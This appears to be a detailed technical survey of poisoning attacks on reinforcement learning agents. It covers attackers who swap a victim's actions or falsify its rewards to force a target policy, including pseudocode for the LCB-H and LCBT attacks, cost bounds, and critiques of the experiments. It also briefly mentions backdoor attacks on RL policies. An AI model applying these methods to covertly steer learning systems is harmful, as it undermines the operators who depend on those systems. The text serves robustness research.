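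When an attacker changes rewards, the learner doesn't have to guess the attacker's limit. In *Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) design algorithms for learners that know the attacker's total budget and for learners that don't. Their attacker, like Liu and Lai's, sees the learner's choice before deciding what to change, but its budget limits the total size of the changes to rewards, not the number of swapped actions.

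## Black-box action poisoning of a learner with finite states and actions

In a bandit problem, a swapped action affects a single reward, but in an environment with states it also affects which state the victim reaches next, and so the rewards it can get in the rest of the episode. The attacker therefore has to judge each substitute action by its long-run value, which depends on what the victim and the attacker do later. Liu and Lai solved this problem in their 2021 paper for environments small enough to list every state and action in a table. They start with an attacker who knows the environment, then consider one who doesn't.

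### Why exchanging two actions costs too much

Swapping "stay" and "right" on the cart's track was a simple example of what Liu and Lai call the exchange attack. In every state, when the victim chooses either the best action or the target action, the attacker sends the other one instead. All other choices go through unchanged. A learner with sublinear regret then settles on the target policy, provided there is only one best policy.

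As with the cart, the attacker has to keep intervening even after the victim has learned the target policy. If the two policies differ everywhere, the attacker has to make almost ten billion swaps in a run of ten billion steps.

### Making every other action look worse

The α-portion attack leaves the target action alone and interferes only with the rest:

```
victim chooses π†(s):          send π†(s)
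victim chooses anything else:  send π†(s)            with probability 1 − α
                               send the worst action  with probability α
```

The worst action is the one with the lowest Q†(s, a), the Q-value under the target policy. As in the pump example, it isn't necessarily the action with the lowest immediate reward.

How well the attack works depends on the minimum gap:

```
Δ_h(s)  =  V†_h(s) − min over a of Q†_h(s, a)
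Δ_min   =  the smallest Δ_h(s) over all states s and steps h
```

V† is the value of the target policy. Δ_min is 0.3 for the cart that the attacker wants to keep in the middle of its track.

Liu and Lai prove that the target policy is the best one in the altered environment by working backwards from the last step, where no later rewards complicate matters. The target action there is worth V†, and any other choice is worth

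```
(1 − α) × V†  +  α × (worst value)   =   V† − α × Δ_h(s)
```

which is less than V† whenever the gap is positive. At the second-to-last step, the victim therefore does best to follow the target policy afterwards, so the same formula applies again, and so on back to step 1. All the wrong actions in a state look equally bad, including the one that is really the best.

Suppose the target action is worth 0.6 and the worst action 0.2. With α = 1, every other action appears to be worth 0.2, which is 0.4 less than the target action. With α = 1/10, every other action appears to be worth 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.56, and the gap shrinks to 0.04. An attacker who knows the environment should therefore set α to 1.

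### From regret to a limit on interventions

The limit on the cart's departures, a regret bound divided by the least regret a departure can add, carries over to the α-portion attack. Liu and Lai show that the expected regret of an episode equals the expected sum of α × Δ_h(s) over the steps at which the victim departs, so each departure adds at least α × Δ_min. If R(T) bounds the regret over T = KH steps,

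```
average cost  ≤  average loss  ≤  R(T) / (α × Δ_min)
```

The cost can be slightly lower than the loss, because the victim sometimes picks the worst action itself and the attacker doesn't need to change it. For the cart, lowering α from 1 to 1/3 raises the limit from 333 departures to 1,000.

This limit holds on average. A limit that holds with probability 1 − p has R(T) + 2H² × √(log(1/p) × R(T)) in place of R(T). With ten steps per episode and p = 0.05, the extra term is about 3.5 times R(T) when R(T) is 10,000 and about 3.5 per cent of R(T) when R(T) is 100 million.

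### Learning the worst action from someone else's episodes

A black-box attacker has to estimate Q† from the victim's own interaction with the environment. To estimate an action's value under the target policy, the attacker needs episodes that follow that policy from the next step to the end, and the victim rarely produces these early in training. Setting α to 1 would make them rarer still, because every departure from the target policy would lead to a bad action.

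Liu and Lai's black-box attack, LCB-H, therefore sets α to 1/H. When the victim departs, the attacker usually sends the target action and only one time in H tries a suspected worst action. Whatever the victim chooses, the rest of the episode then follows the target policy with a probability of more than 1/e, or about 37 per cent. During an episode, the attacker does the following at each step:

```
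victim chooses a in state s
if a = π†(s):                       send a                              w_h = 1
otherwise, with probability 1/H:    send the non-target action
                                    with the lowest L_h(s, ·)           w_h = 0
otherwise:                          send π†(s)                          w_h = H/(H − 1)
```

When the episode ends, it goes back through the record from the last step to the first, with ã_h for the action it sent:

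```
start with G = 0 and ρ = 1
for h = H, H−1, ..., 1:
    sample          =  r_h + ρ × G
    Q̂_h(s_h, ã_h)   =  average of all n samples so far for this state, action and step
    L_h(s_h, ã_h)   =  Q̂_h(s_h, ã_h) − (e(H − h) + 1) × √( 2 log(2SAT/p) / n )
    G  becomes  r_h + G
    ρ  becomes  w_h × ρ
```

S and A are the numbers of states and actions. G is the sum of the rewards that came after the step, and ρ corrects for the bad actions the attacker sometimes sent after it.

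The correction is importance sampling, a standard statistical method. Each weight w_h is the probability that the target policy would choose the action, divided by the probability that the attacker would send it. If the victim departs from the target policy and the attacker sends the target action, those probabilities are 1 and 1 − 1/H, so the weight is H/(H − 1). A deliberately bad action gets a weight of 0 because the target policy would never choose it, so the rewards that follow it don't count towards the estimates for earlier steps.

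An episode on the cart's track, with three steps and a weight of 3/2, shows how this works:

1. From position 2, the controller chooses "right". The attacker sends "left", and the cart reaches position 1 for a reward of 0.2.
2. The controller chooses "stay", but the target action at position 1 is "right". The attacker sends "right", which earns 0.5 and gets a weight of 1.5.
3. The controller chooses "stay", the target action at position 2. It earns another 0.5 with a weight of 1.

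The sample for "left" at the first step is 0.2 + 1.5 × (0.5 + 0.5) = 1.7, although the true value of "left" is 1.2. One time in three, the attacker would have sent a bad action at the second step, and the sample would have been 0.2. The samples therefore average (1.7 + 1.7 + 0.2) / 3 = 1.2, which is the true value.

The attacker then substitutes the non-target action with the smallest lower confidence bound L, a rule from Liu and Lai's bandit attack. L starts at minus infinity, so in each state and step the attacker tries every non-target action once before repeating any.

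The margin is much wider than in a bandit problem because a sample can include up to H rewards. In Liu and Lai's main experiment, with p = 0.05, the margin would be about 199/√n at the first of ten steps and 7.8/√n at the last. Reducing it to 0.1 would take about four million samples at the first step and 6,100 at the last.

### Why the attacker holds back

A larger α would make the wrong actions look worse, but the weights would grow too large. Over the nine remaining steps of a ten-step episode, the weight ρ can reach 1/(1 − α)^9. The table gives this maximum, along with the apparent gap when the true gap is 0.4.

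| α | Apparent gap | Largest value of ρ |
|---|---|---|
| 1/100 | 0.004 | 1.09 |
| 1/10 | 0.04 | 2.58 |
| 1/2 | 0.2 | 512 |
| 9/10 | 0.36 | 1 billion |

With α = 1/H, ρ never exceeds e (about 2.72), however long the episode is, which is why e appears in the margin. At α = 1/2, the confidence margin for the first step would have to be almost 200 times as wide, and the attacker would need nearly 40,000 times as many samples to shrink it to the same size.

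Holding back also happens to help an attacker who cares mainly about what the machine does. With ten steps per episode, the environment receives the target action at least 90 per cent of the time on average, even in the first episode and even if the victim never chooses it. For this attacker, poisoning the victim's learning mostly saves work, because a victim that has learned the target policy seldom needs correcting.

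### The guarantee for an unknown environment

Liu and Lai's Theorem 2 states that, with probability at least 1 − 4p,

```
cost ≤ loss ≤  H × ( R(T) + 2H² × √(log(1/p) × R(T)) ) / Δ_min
               +  307 × S × A × H⁴ × log(2SAT/p) / Δ_min²
```

The first line is the earlier bound with α = 1/H. The second arises because the attacker doesn't know the environment and has to find the worst action in every state at every step. It grows only with log T, so in a long enough run the victim's regret determines how the total grows.

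The required run can be very long. For the cart, the second line alone is about 40 million for a run of 10,000 episodes, which has only 30,000 steps. The second line drops below the number of steps only after about 20 million episodes.

### An environment that the attack keeps changing

In Theorem 2, R(T) bounds the victim's dynamic regret, because the attacker changes its substitutes as its estimates improve:

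```
D-Regret(K) = sum over episodes k of [ value of the best policy for episode k

− value of the victim's policy in episode k ]
```

Both values refer to the environment as the attacker has altered it in that episode. This standard is harder to meet than ordinary regret. *Model-Free Non-Stationary RL* (Mao, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) cites earlier work in which a standard learner's regret can grow linearly if the environment changes and the learner doesn't adapt. Old experience then misleads the learner. Theorem 2 can't simply use a learner's published regret bound, because such bounds usually assume a fixed environment.

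The theorem also can't assume that every learner has low dynamic regret. *Efficient Restarts in Non-Stationary Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines an environment's variation budget as the total change in its rewards and transitions from episode to episode. Mao and colleagues prove that in the worst case, no learner can keep its dynamic regret below the order of T^(2/3) × (variation budget)^(1/3). If the budget grows in proportion to T, so does this worst-case regret.

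LCB-H probably causes much less change than that. Its confidence bounds limit how often it can pick a substitute that isn't the worst action to the order of log T for each state, step and action. If no other action ties with the worst one, the attacker settles on its substitutes and the environment then changes only rarely. The variation budget is then also of order log T.

A learner designed for changing environments could cope with this. Mao and colleagues' RestartQ-UCB discards its memory on a schedule, and its dynamic regret matches the limit above except for a factor that depends on H. If that guarantee also holds when the changes depend on the learner's choices, Theorem 2 limits the attack cost to roughly the order of T^(2/3). The attack would still succeed while intervening in a shrinking share of steps, but its cost would far exceed log T, partly because the learner explores again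 after every restart.

Low dynamic regret remains an unproven assumption for ordinary learners, and Liu and Lai list it among their limitations. They remove the assumption for one learner by analysing that learner directly.

### The attack on UCB-H

Jin, Bubeck and colleagues (2018), in *Is Q-learning Provably Efficient?*, introduced UCB-H, which applies the optimism of UCB to problems with states. The learner keeps a table of Q-values, one for each state, action and step. All of them start at H, the highest total reward an episode could give. It always chooses the action with the highest entry and then updates that entry:

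```
new Q  =  (1 − α_t) × old Q  +  α_t × ( reward + estimated value of next state + b_t )

α_t = (H + 1) / (H + t)          b_t = c × √( H³ × log(SAT/p) / t )
```

Here t counts how often the learner has chosen that action in that state and step, and c is a constant. The learning rate α_t has nothing to do with the attacker's α. It gives recent experience more weight than a plain average would, which Jin and colleagues found essential for a good regret bound. (The version in Liu and Lai's appendix starts the table at 0, presumably by mistake, since their proof uses H. A learner that started at 0 would stick with the first action it tried in each state and step.)

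In a fixed environment, UCB-H's regret is at most of order √(H⁴SAT), ignoring logarithmic factors. At the size of the main experiment, this is about 71 million over a billion episodes, or 0.07 per episode. More efficient learners have appeared since, including UCB-Advantage, whose bound is smaller by a factor of H according to *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026). By the argument for the α-portion attack, attacking such a learner successfully would also take fewer interventions.

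Liu and Lai's Theorem 3 limits the attack on UCB-H without assuming anything about dynamic regret:

```
cost ≤ loss ≤ order of   H⁵ log(2H/p)  +  S A H⁴ / Δ_min  +  H¹⁰ S A log(2SAT/p) / Δ_min²
```

The proof starts from the fact that the attacker never tampers with the target action. With high probability, UCB-H's estimate for that action therefore stays at or above its true value, and UCB-H picks another action only if that action's estimate is at least as high. But once the attacker has found the worst substitute, the victim's recorded results for a wrong action fall short of the target's value by at least Δ_min/H on average. Only the bonus b_t and overestimates of later states can make up the difference, and both shrink as the victim keeps trying the action. The victim therefore tries each wrong action on the order of log T times before largely dropping it.

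So the attack still works on UCB-H despite the moving environment, which was the main doubt about applying Theorem 2 to it. The bound has a factor of H¹⁰ instead of H⁴, though, and the proof doesn't cover any other learner. Tampering that grows only logarithmically also can't be enough against every efficient learner. Rangi and colleagues point to BARBAR-RL, which an attacker can't force onto a bad target policy if the attacker's total tampering grows more slowly than √T.

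### A billion episodes on a ring

Liu and Lai tested LCB-H on the ring of ten positions. The victim can move one or two positions in either direction or stay put, and each episode lasts ten steps. A move succeeds with a probability between 50 and 100 per cent that depends on the position and the move. When it fails, the victim lands at random on one of the five nearest positions, including its own. Each reward is 0 or 1, with an average of 0.2, 0.35, 0.5, 0.65 or 0.8. The target policy was random, except that it never included the worst action.

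The three victims were UCB-H, UCB-B and UCBVI-CH. UCB-B, like UCB-H, comes from Jin and colleagues, and it adjusts its bonus to how much the observed values vary. UCBVI-CH estimates the probabilities of moving between states and plans with them. Each run lasted a billion episodes, or ten billion steps, and took about 20 hours on one processor core.

Against all three victims, cost and loss grew like log T. The vertical axes of Liu and Lai's plots give upper limits for both: 200 million steps for UCB-H, 150 million for UCB-B and 60 million for UCBVI-CH. The victims therefore departed from the target policy in at most 2, 1.5 and 0.6 per cent of all steps, respectively.

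LCB-H also did almost as well as a white-box attacker. But that attacker used α = 1/10, like LCB-H, although it could have used α = 1. The comparison shows that finding the worst actions added little to the attack cost. It doesn't show how much the attacker loses by using the smaller α, which the theory suggests could be a factor of ten. A white-box attacker with α = 1 would be the natural benchmark, but the experiments don't include one.

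Liu and Lai also report that cost and loss were about H/Δ_min times the victim's regret, as Theorem 2 predicts. This only roughly checks the theorem, because they plot regret from runs without an attacker, while the theorem concerns regret in the altered environment.

A second test used a 4 × 4 grid with four blocked cells. The best route takes five moves and includes a jump over an obstacle, which earns an extra reward. The attacker wants the victim to take a six-move route instead. Cost and loss again grew like log T. According to the description, though, every action at the finish gives a reward of 1 and returns the victim to the start. The minimum gap there is zero, so neither theorem applies. The victim would also have no reason to prefer the target action at the finish, so a strict count of departures would grow with every visit. The reported growth makes sense only if the count excludes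 the finish.

### How loose the guarantees are

Theorem 2 puts no real limit on the number of interventions in the ring experiment. With p = 0.05, its exploration term is about 4.7 billion / Δ_min², which exceeds the ten billion steps of the run unless Δ_min is above about 0.69. But at the last step of an episode, the gap is the difference between two average rewards, so Δ_min can't exceed 0.6. The bound would therefore hold even if the victim departed from the target policy at every step, whatever rewards and target policy the experiment used.

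The real gap was probably much smaller. The averages differ by multiples of 0.15, and Δ_min is the smallest gap over all ten positions. If the draws were independent, there is a more than 95 per cent chance that Δ_min was 0.15 or less. At 0.15, the exploration term is 209 billion, about 21 times the length of the run and over a thousand times the largest loss that the plots could show. The leading term of Theorem 3, without its constant, is 68,000 times the length of the run. It would fall below the number of steps only in a run of around 10^15 steps.

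The proofs add to the excess through several simplifications. They apply the smallest gap to every state, although most states have larger gaps. They allow for weights of up to e throughout, although the weights approach 1 as the victim learns to choose the target action. They also treat each estimate as if it varied over its full range. Liu and Lai suggest that using the actual variance could tighten the bound.

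The victim in the experiment also can't have exactly matched the one in Theorem 3, whose proof needs a bonus constant c of at least 2. With c = 2, the bonus is still 0.11 after an action has been tried ten million times, while the attack makes a wrong action at the last step look worse by at most 0.06. If the victim visits all positions about equally often, I roughly estimate that it would choose wrong actions some 400 million times at the last step alone, twice the plot's upper limit. The simulated UCB-H must have used a smaller constant, which Liu and Lai don't report.

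The theorems are still useful because they show that the number of interventions can grow more slowly than the length of the run, and that longer episodes and smaller gaps make the attack harder. The evidence that the attack needs few interventions in practice comes from two small simulated environments.

### What the attacker must have

The target policy must not prescribe the worst action in any state at any step. "Stay put everywhere" broke this condition for the cart at position 1. A single exception brings Δ_min to zero, and Liu and Lai warn that cost or loss may then grow linearly. A black-box attacker doesn't know the environment, so it can't check the condition in advance and may discover only after millions of samples that it has no worse action to send.

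A black-box attacker still has to know a good deal. To use LCB-H, the attacker needs the episode length to set α and the weights, and must recognise which step the victim is at. The margin in LCB-H also depends on the number of states and actions and the planned length of the run, but only logarithmically, so rough guesses would be enough.

The attack also depends on the victim exploring less and less. Many practical learners instead take a random action in a fixed share of steps. If that share is 5 per cent and there are five actions, the victim departs from the target policy in at least 4 per cent of steps however long it trains, and the attacker has to keep intervening at a similar rate.

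Above all, the attacker has to see and control every step. It may need to intervene very few times, but it can't know in advance when. Suppose the best action in some state is worth 0.9, the target action 0.6 and the worst 0.2, and the attacker sometimes fails to intervene when the victim chooses the best action. With α = 1, the target action still looks better to the victim as long as the attacker misses fewer than 57 per cent of these choices. With α = 1/10, the limit is 12 per cent. The small α that lets LCB-H work without knowing the environment therefore also makes it sensitive to missed interventions, a case that Liu and Lai don't analyse.

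## Action poisoning when states and actions are continuous

LCB-H keeps a separate average for every state, action and step. That works for five moves on a ring of ten positions, but a steering angle can take infinitely many values, and a car may never return to the same spot. Each average would include at most one sample. LCB-H also tries every unused action before repeating any, so it would keep trying new angles forever and never settle on a bad one.

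Luo and colleagues get around this by grouping similar actions and similar states, so the attacker learns something about a whole range of angles from one sample. Their attack is called LCBT (Lower Confidence Bound Tree). *Action-Manipulation Attack and Defense to X-Armed Bandits* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2022), an earlier paper with the same first author, used a similar tree on a simpler problem, attacking a bandit learner with a continuous range of arms and no states.

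### Close enough counts

Because a victim will rarely choose exactly the target action π†(s), the attacker leaves any action within a radius r_a of it unchanged. A victim seeking reward therefore learns the best policy within the acceptable actions, which Luo and colleagues write π°, rather than the target policy itself. The minimum gap Δ_min is now the smallest difference between the value of π° and the value of taking the worst action and then following π°.

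A larger radius helps the attacker because the victim hits an acceptable action by chance more often, and because the best acceptable policy may be worth more, which would widen the gap. But it also gives the attacker less control. The target policy is usually not the best one available, so the reward tends to rise towards one side of the acceptable set, and the victim drifts to that edge.

### An attacker who knows the worst action

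The white-box version, called the oracle attack, sends the worst action whenever the victim's choice is unacceptable. This is Liu and Lai's α-portion attack with α = 1, so their limit on the number of interventions still applies, with the new Δ_min. If the attacker waits some episodes before starting, each can add at most H steps to the loss.

The attacker may still want to wait, because the attack makes the reward drop abruptly at the edge of the acceptable range. Normally an angle just outside the range earns almost as much as one just inside, so a learner can improve in small steps. Under attack, every unacceptable action has the same bad result, so the victim can't tell which way to turn. If the acceptable set is small, the victim may take very long to find it. But waiting helps only if ordinary learning happens to take the victim near the target.

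### Searching for the worst action with a tree

A black-box attacker has to find the worst action from the victim's episodes. For each of the H steps in an episode, it builds a binary tree. The root covers all actions, and each node's two children cover half of its range each. One action, such as the midpoint, represents each node's range. The attacker also divides the state space into M cells and keeps a separate average for every combination of node and cell.

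When the victim chooses an unacceptable action, the attacker does the following:

1. It starts at the root and moves to whichever child has the lower bound, until it reaches a leaf.
2. It sends that leaf's action to the environment.
3. After the episode, it updates the leaf's average and computes a new lower bound L.
4. It splits the leaf in two if the statistical error has fallen to the leaf's width or below.
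5. It passes the bounds up the tree. A parent takes the lower of its children's bounds, or its own L if that is higher.

```
L  =  estimated value − statistical error − cell width − ν × ρ^D

statistical error  =  (H − h + 1) × √( ln( 2Mk × nodes / δ ) / (2n) )
```

Here n is the number of samples for this leaf and cell, k is the current episode, "nodes" is the total number of nodes in all H trees, D is the leaf's depth, and δ is a small allowance for error. The widths are in units of reward. The cell width is the most the value can differ between two states in a cell, and ν × ρ^D is the most it can differ between two actions in the leaf's range.

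Suppose actions run from −1 to 1. The tree starts with two leaves, one covering −1 to 0 and represented by −0.5, the other covering 0 to 1 and represented by 0.5. If −0.5 looks worse, the attacker keeps sending it until more samples would hardly help, because most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the width of the range. Then it splits that range in half and tries −0.75 and −0.25. The tree ends up dividing the actions more finely around bad ones than elsewhere.

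### What the bound promises

In this one-dimensional case each split halves the width, so a leaf needs four times as many samples as its parent before it can split. A full level also has twice as many leaves as the one above. Every further level therefore takes eight times as many samples, and K episodes can pay for only about K^(1/3) nodes. In general the number of nodes is of order K^E, where E is d/(d + 2) for d-dimensional actions if each split halves the range along one dimension. The resulting limit on the cost, with R for the dynamic regret and w for the cell width, is

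```
2 × ( R + 2H² × √( ln(1/δ) × R ) ) / (Δ_min − 2w)
   +  18 × M × H² × ln( 2MHK²/δ ) × (nodes in all H trees) / (Δ_min − 2w)²
```

or, leaving out constants and the gap, R(T) + M·H³·K^E·log(MT).

The proof needs the value of an action under π° to change smoothly with both the action and the state. It also needs 2w to be smaller than Δ_min. A black-box attacker knows neither the smoothness nor the gap, so it has to guess how finely to divide the states. If the cells are too wide, the bound no longer applies. If they are narrower than necessary, M grows, and it grows exponentially with the number of state dimensions. Luo and colleagues' three test tasks show how fast:

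| Task | Radius | Share of actions accepted | Cells M | Exponent E | Steps in the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slider on a rod (1 dimension) | 0.0625 | 6% | 16 | 1/3 | 300,000 |
| Vehicle on a plane (2 dimensions) | 0.31 | 7.5% | 81 | 1/2 | 1 million |
| Five-dimensional version of the vehicle | 0.497 | 0.5% | 59,049 | 5/7 | 1 million |

The last two tasks use nine intervals per dimension. Dividing each of the Meta-World robot arm's 39 readings into nine intervals would give more than 10^37 cells.

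Like the bounds for LCB-H, this one is far too loose to limit anything in the experiments. With rewards between 0 and 1, the gap at the last step of an episode can't exceed 1. Even if no tree grows beyond its first three nodes, the second term for the vehicle at δ = 0.05 is therefore at least 146 million interventions, but the run has only a million steps. For the five-dimensional task, the second term is at least 127 billion interventions.

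### A later attack erases the rest of the episode

A more serious problem is that LCBT's value samples can lose all their future reward. A sample for a substituted action should be its immediate reward plus the future reward under π°. But the victim often departs again later in the same episode, and the attacker then sends another bad action. LCBT gives such a step an importance weight of 0 and every other step a weight of 1, then multiplies the weights together, so a single later attack makes the product 0.

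In the cart example, sending "left" from position 2 is worth 1.2 (0.2 at once and 1.0 later) if the controller follows the target policy afterwards. If the attacker intervenes again in half of the episodes, half of LCBT's samples are 1.2 and half are 0.2, so the average is 0.7. In LCB-H, weights slightly above 1 make up for the zeros. LCBT has no such weights because it sends a bad action at every departure from the target policy. Sending a bad action every time also removes the factor H that multiplies the regret in LCB-H's bound.

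Luo and colleagues' proof treats the samples as correct on average, which holds only if the victim makes no later departures and otherwise acts as π° would. So the proof of the black-box bound has a gap here. The error shrinks as the victim settles down, but slowly. Even when 90 per cent of choices are acceptable, about 61 per cent of the samples for the first of ten steps contain nothing but the immediate reward, if departures are independent. (The printed algorithm also skips the rewards of unattacked steps when it adds up the future, which is probably a slip, since the formula in the text includes them.)

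Early in training, then, the attacker in effect looks for the action with the lowest immediate reward. In a task like the pump, where the most damaging action gives the highest immediate reward, it could easily pick the wrong substitute. This problem wouldn't show up in the three test tasks, because in all of them the action that does immediate harm is also bad in the long run.

### Three tasks, three learners

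The slider moves along a rod that runs from −1 to 1. It earns more the farther it moves, but if it leaves the rod it receives a reward of −1 and the episode ends. The target policy keeps it between −0.7 and 0.7. The vehicle earns more the closer it gets to a central point, and the target policy keeps it at least one unit away. The victims were PPO and two algorithms built for continuous actions, DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient) and its more stable successor TD3.

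After training, Luo and colleagues ran the target policy for 100,000 steps and checked how often the victim would have chosen an acceptable action in the same states. These are the percentages for the longer of two training periods:

| Task | Victim | Oracle attack | LCBT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slider | DDPG | 99.9 | 99.1 |
| Slider | PPO | 98.6 | 99.5 |
| Vehicle | DDPG | 77.5 | 70.7 |
| Vehicle | TD3 | 99.9 | 98.6 |
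| Five dimensions | DDPG | 88.1 | 64.6 |
| Five dimensions | TD3 | 98.3 | 97.4 |

LCBT performs nearly as well as the oracle attack against PPO and TD3, but not against DDPG in the two harder tasks. Even with 70.7 per cent agreement, the victim would match the target throughout only about 3 per cent of ten-step episodes if the misses were independent. The tables give no spread between runs, and DDPG's score under the oracle attack on the vehicle fell from 83.6 to 77.5 per cent with further training, so small differences in score mean little.

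Luo and colleagues plot the number of attacked steps as curves but give no totals. The curves flatten over time, and on the vehicle task TD3 needs fewer interventions than DDPG. They conclude that TD3 copes better with a changing environment. But the oracle attack on that task starts in the first episode and always sends the worst action, so the environment doesn't change, and DDPG does badly there too. It seems more likely that DDPG is the weaker learner on this task.

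The slider task is a weak test of the search because exactly half of the possible moves send the slider over an end, wherever it stands on the rod. If the nodes use midpoints, one of the first two leaves already contains such a move for every position except the exact centre. The task also breaks the smoothness assumption, because the value drops abruptly where a move carries the slider past an end.

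In five dimensions the attacker has the opposite problem, because 100,000 episodes spread over 59,049 cells give each cell fewer than two visits per step of the episode on average. Visits surely cluster, but most estimates must still rest on very little data. TD3 learned the target anyway, which suggests that almost any substitute was bad enough, since most moves are worse than heading for the centre. A comparison with an attacker who picks substitutes at random would show how much the tree contributes, but the experiments compare LCBT only with the oracle and with no attack. This was also the only task where the attacker waited, for 50 episodes with DDPG and 100 with TD3.

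### Do these learners meet the theorem's condition?

None of the three has a proven sublinear bound on dynamic regret, which the theorem needs to guarantee a sublinear cost. Luo and colleagues take their definition of dynamic regret from *Dynamic Regret of Policy Optimization in Non-stationary Environments* (Fei, Yang and colleagues, 2020), which introduces two other algorithms, POWER and POWER++, and proves bounds for them. Those bounds wouldn't cover this attack either, because they assume that only the rewards change between episodes, whereas a swapped action also changes where the victim ends up.

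For PPO, there has been some progress on proving convergence, which is a weaker property. *An Approximate Ascent Approach To Prove Convergence of PPO* (2026) proves it under the usual assumptions for policy-gradient methods, with constants described in the paper as "huge". *A Closed-Loop Non-Asymptotic Convergence Analysis of PPO with Learned Critics and Clipping* (2026) covers a version closer to practice, under a restricted training regime. Convergence doesn't by itself limit how much a learner loses when an attacker keeps changing the environment.

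DDPG and TD3 also normally add random noise to their actions during training. Unless the noise shrinks, the attacker has to keep intervening, as with any learner that never stops exploring. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 in each direction, a common setting, would carry even a perfectly trained vehicle outside its radius of 0.31 in about 0.8 per cent of steps, or about 8,000 in a million. The flattening of the curves is therefore an empirical result from these particular runs and does not follow from the theorem.

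### Attacks on deep learners without a cost bound

Four years earlier, Sun, Huo and Huang (2020) had already poisoned PPO and three similar learners in *Vulnerability-Aware Poisoning Mechanism for Online RL with Unknown Dynamics*. Their attack, VA2C-P, intercepts each batch of experience before the victim learns from it and may alter the states, actions or rewards. It can alter only a limited number of batches, each by a limited amount, so it selects those where a change would shift the victim's policy most. It predicts that shift by training an imitation of the victim on the same data, so even in the black-box version the attacker must know which learning algorithm the victim uses. Sun and colleagues show that, for a single step, relabelling a recorded action has the same effect on learning as swapping the executed one. In targeted tests on pole balancing and Lunar Lander, the attacker wanted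 the victim to always go right. VA2C-P succeeded with relatively small changes, while an adapted attack on observations mostly failed. Sun and colleagues do not prove a bound on the number of interventions needed to impose a target policy.

More recent papers apply similar ideas to other kinds of tampering. *UNIDOOR* (2025), a backdoor attack, sets no radius and tries to bring the action as close as possible to the target. In *Beware Untrusted Simulators* (2026), another backdoor attack induced the chosen continuous action in over 92 per cent of triggered states. *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026) gives a test of whether an attacker can impose a target policy by altering rewards with little tampering, and extends it to continuous spaces and to sets of acceptable actions. The extension to sets requires all policies that take only acceptable actions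 to visit the same states, because otherwise the victim may reach a state where the attack doesn't work. Luo and colleagues avoid that problem by requiring a positive gap in every state, including those the target policy never visits, which is a strong assumption about an environment the attacker doesn't know.

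## When changing actions is not enough, and what changing rewards adds

As the cart example showed, an attacker who can only swap actions, or only report rewards between 0 and 1, can't impose every target policy. Rangi and colleagues overcome both limits by combining the two methods.

### One junction, three attacks

A hypothetical delivery robot makes two moves per episode. It starts at a junction, where turning left gives a reward of 0.1 and leads to a storeroom, and turning right gives 0.5 and leads to a dock. Unloading gives 0.1 in the storeroom and 0.9 at the dock, and any other action in either place gives 0.5. The attacker's target policy is to turn left at the junction and to unload in either place. The attacker never interferes when the robot chooses a target action.

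| What the attacker changes | Apparent value of turning right | Value of turning left |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.5 + 0.9 = 1.4 | 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2 |
| Rewards only | 0 + 0.9 = 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Actions only | 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2 at best | 0.2 |
| Both | 0 + 0.1 = 0.1 | 0.2 |

If the attacker can change only rewards, it can report a reward of 0 for turning right, but the robot still reaches the dock and earns 0.9 there. Changing only actions lets the attacker send the robot left whenever it chooses right, which just makes the two choices equal. If the attacker sends the robot left and also reports a reward of 0, choosing right looks worse than choosing left.

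Rangi and colleagues' own example has two states. The target policy receives a reward of 0.25 twice, while the alternative moves the victim to a state where the target action gives a reward of 0.6. If the attacker changes only rewards, the alternative still totals at least 0.6, against 0.5 for the target policy. If the attacker changes only actions, the two policies again tie, which counts as failure because the target policy has to be strictly the best. A summary table in the paper lists both single-method attacks as "infeasible", but the theorem proves only that each fails for some environments and target policies.

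The failure of reward changes also depends on the rule that the attacker leaves target actions untouched. This rule lets the attacker eventually stop tampering, but it is necessary only in states that the target policy visits. A robot that turns left never reaches the dock, so the attacker could report a reward of 0.05 for unloading there and 0 for anything else. Turning right would then be worth only 0.05, and the robot would soon stop doing it, leaving the attacker with no more rewards to falsify.

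Suppose instead that a left turn also leads to the dock one time in ten. Turning left is then worth 0.28, still far less than 0.9. Changing rewards alone is not enough in this version, because the attacker would have to falsify the dock's reward in a tenth of all episodes for as long as the robot runs.

### The combined attack

Rangi and colleagues' combined attack follows a simple rule:

```
victim chooses π†(s):          send π†(s), pass on the true reward
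victim chooses anything else:  send π†(s), report a reward of 0
```

After a departure, the victim moves exactly as if it had chosen the target action, so all it loses is that action's reward. Let r_min be the lowest average reward of any target action. It takes the place of the minimum gap in the earlier limit on departures:

```
number of departures  ≤  R(T) / r_min
```

If the regret over T episodes is of order √T, the number of swaps and the total change in rewards are also of order √T. For the robot, r_min is 0.1, so if regret is at most 100 over 10,000 episodes, there are at most 1,000 departures in 20,000 steps.

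The attacker needs to know only the target policy and doesn't have to search for a worst action. Its rule never changes, so the victim faces a fixed environment. An ordinary regret bound is enough in this case, whereas the general guarantee for LCB-H requires a bound on dynamic regret. From the first episode on, the environment receives the target action at every step, whatever the victim chooses.

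The attack requires every target action to have a positive reward. Rangi and colleagues assume that all average rewards are above 0, and describe this as avoiding "minor technicality issues". In practice, this assumption can be a serious restriction, since many robots receive no reward until they reach a goal. Before then, the reward is already 0, so reporting 0 changes nothing and the attack again produces ties.

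An attacker who knows the environment can report a reward slightly below the target action's average instead of 0. These rewards look more plausible but give the victim less incentive to choose the target action. If the robot loses only 0.05 by departing from that action, the limit on departures doubles to 2,000.

### How this fits with a logarithmic cost

Rangi and colleagues also argue that no attack can succeed with less than order √T total tampering. Their argument rests on BARBAR-RL's resistance to smaller amounts. Its regret in the true environment is at most of order √T + C² when the attacker's changes add up to C. If C grows more slowly than √T, then C² grows more slowly than T, and the average loss per episode shrinks to zero. The victim therefore can't be following a clearly inferior policy most of the time. With a million episodes and C = 100, for example, C² is 10,000, or 0.01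 per episode.

This result is compatible with the logarithmic attack cost that Liu and Lai proved for action poisoning in 2021, because the two results cover different target policies and learners.

| Attack | Target policies covered | Assumption about the victim | Order of the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| LCB-H on UCB-H | Never the worst action | It runs UCB-H | log T |
| LCB-H on other learners | Never the worst action | Dynamic regret at most R(T) | R(T) + log T |
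| Combined attack of Rangi and colleagues | Every target action pays more than 0 | Ordinary regret of order √T | √T |

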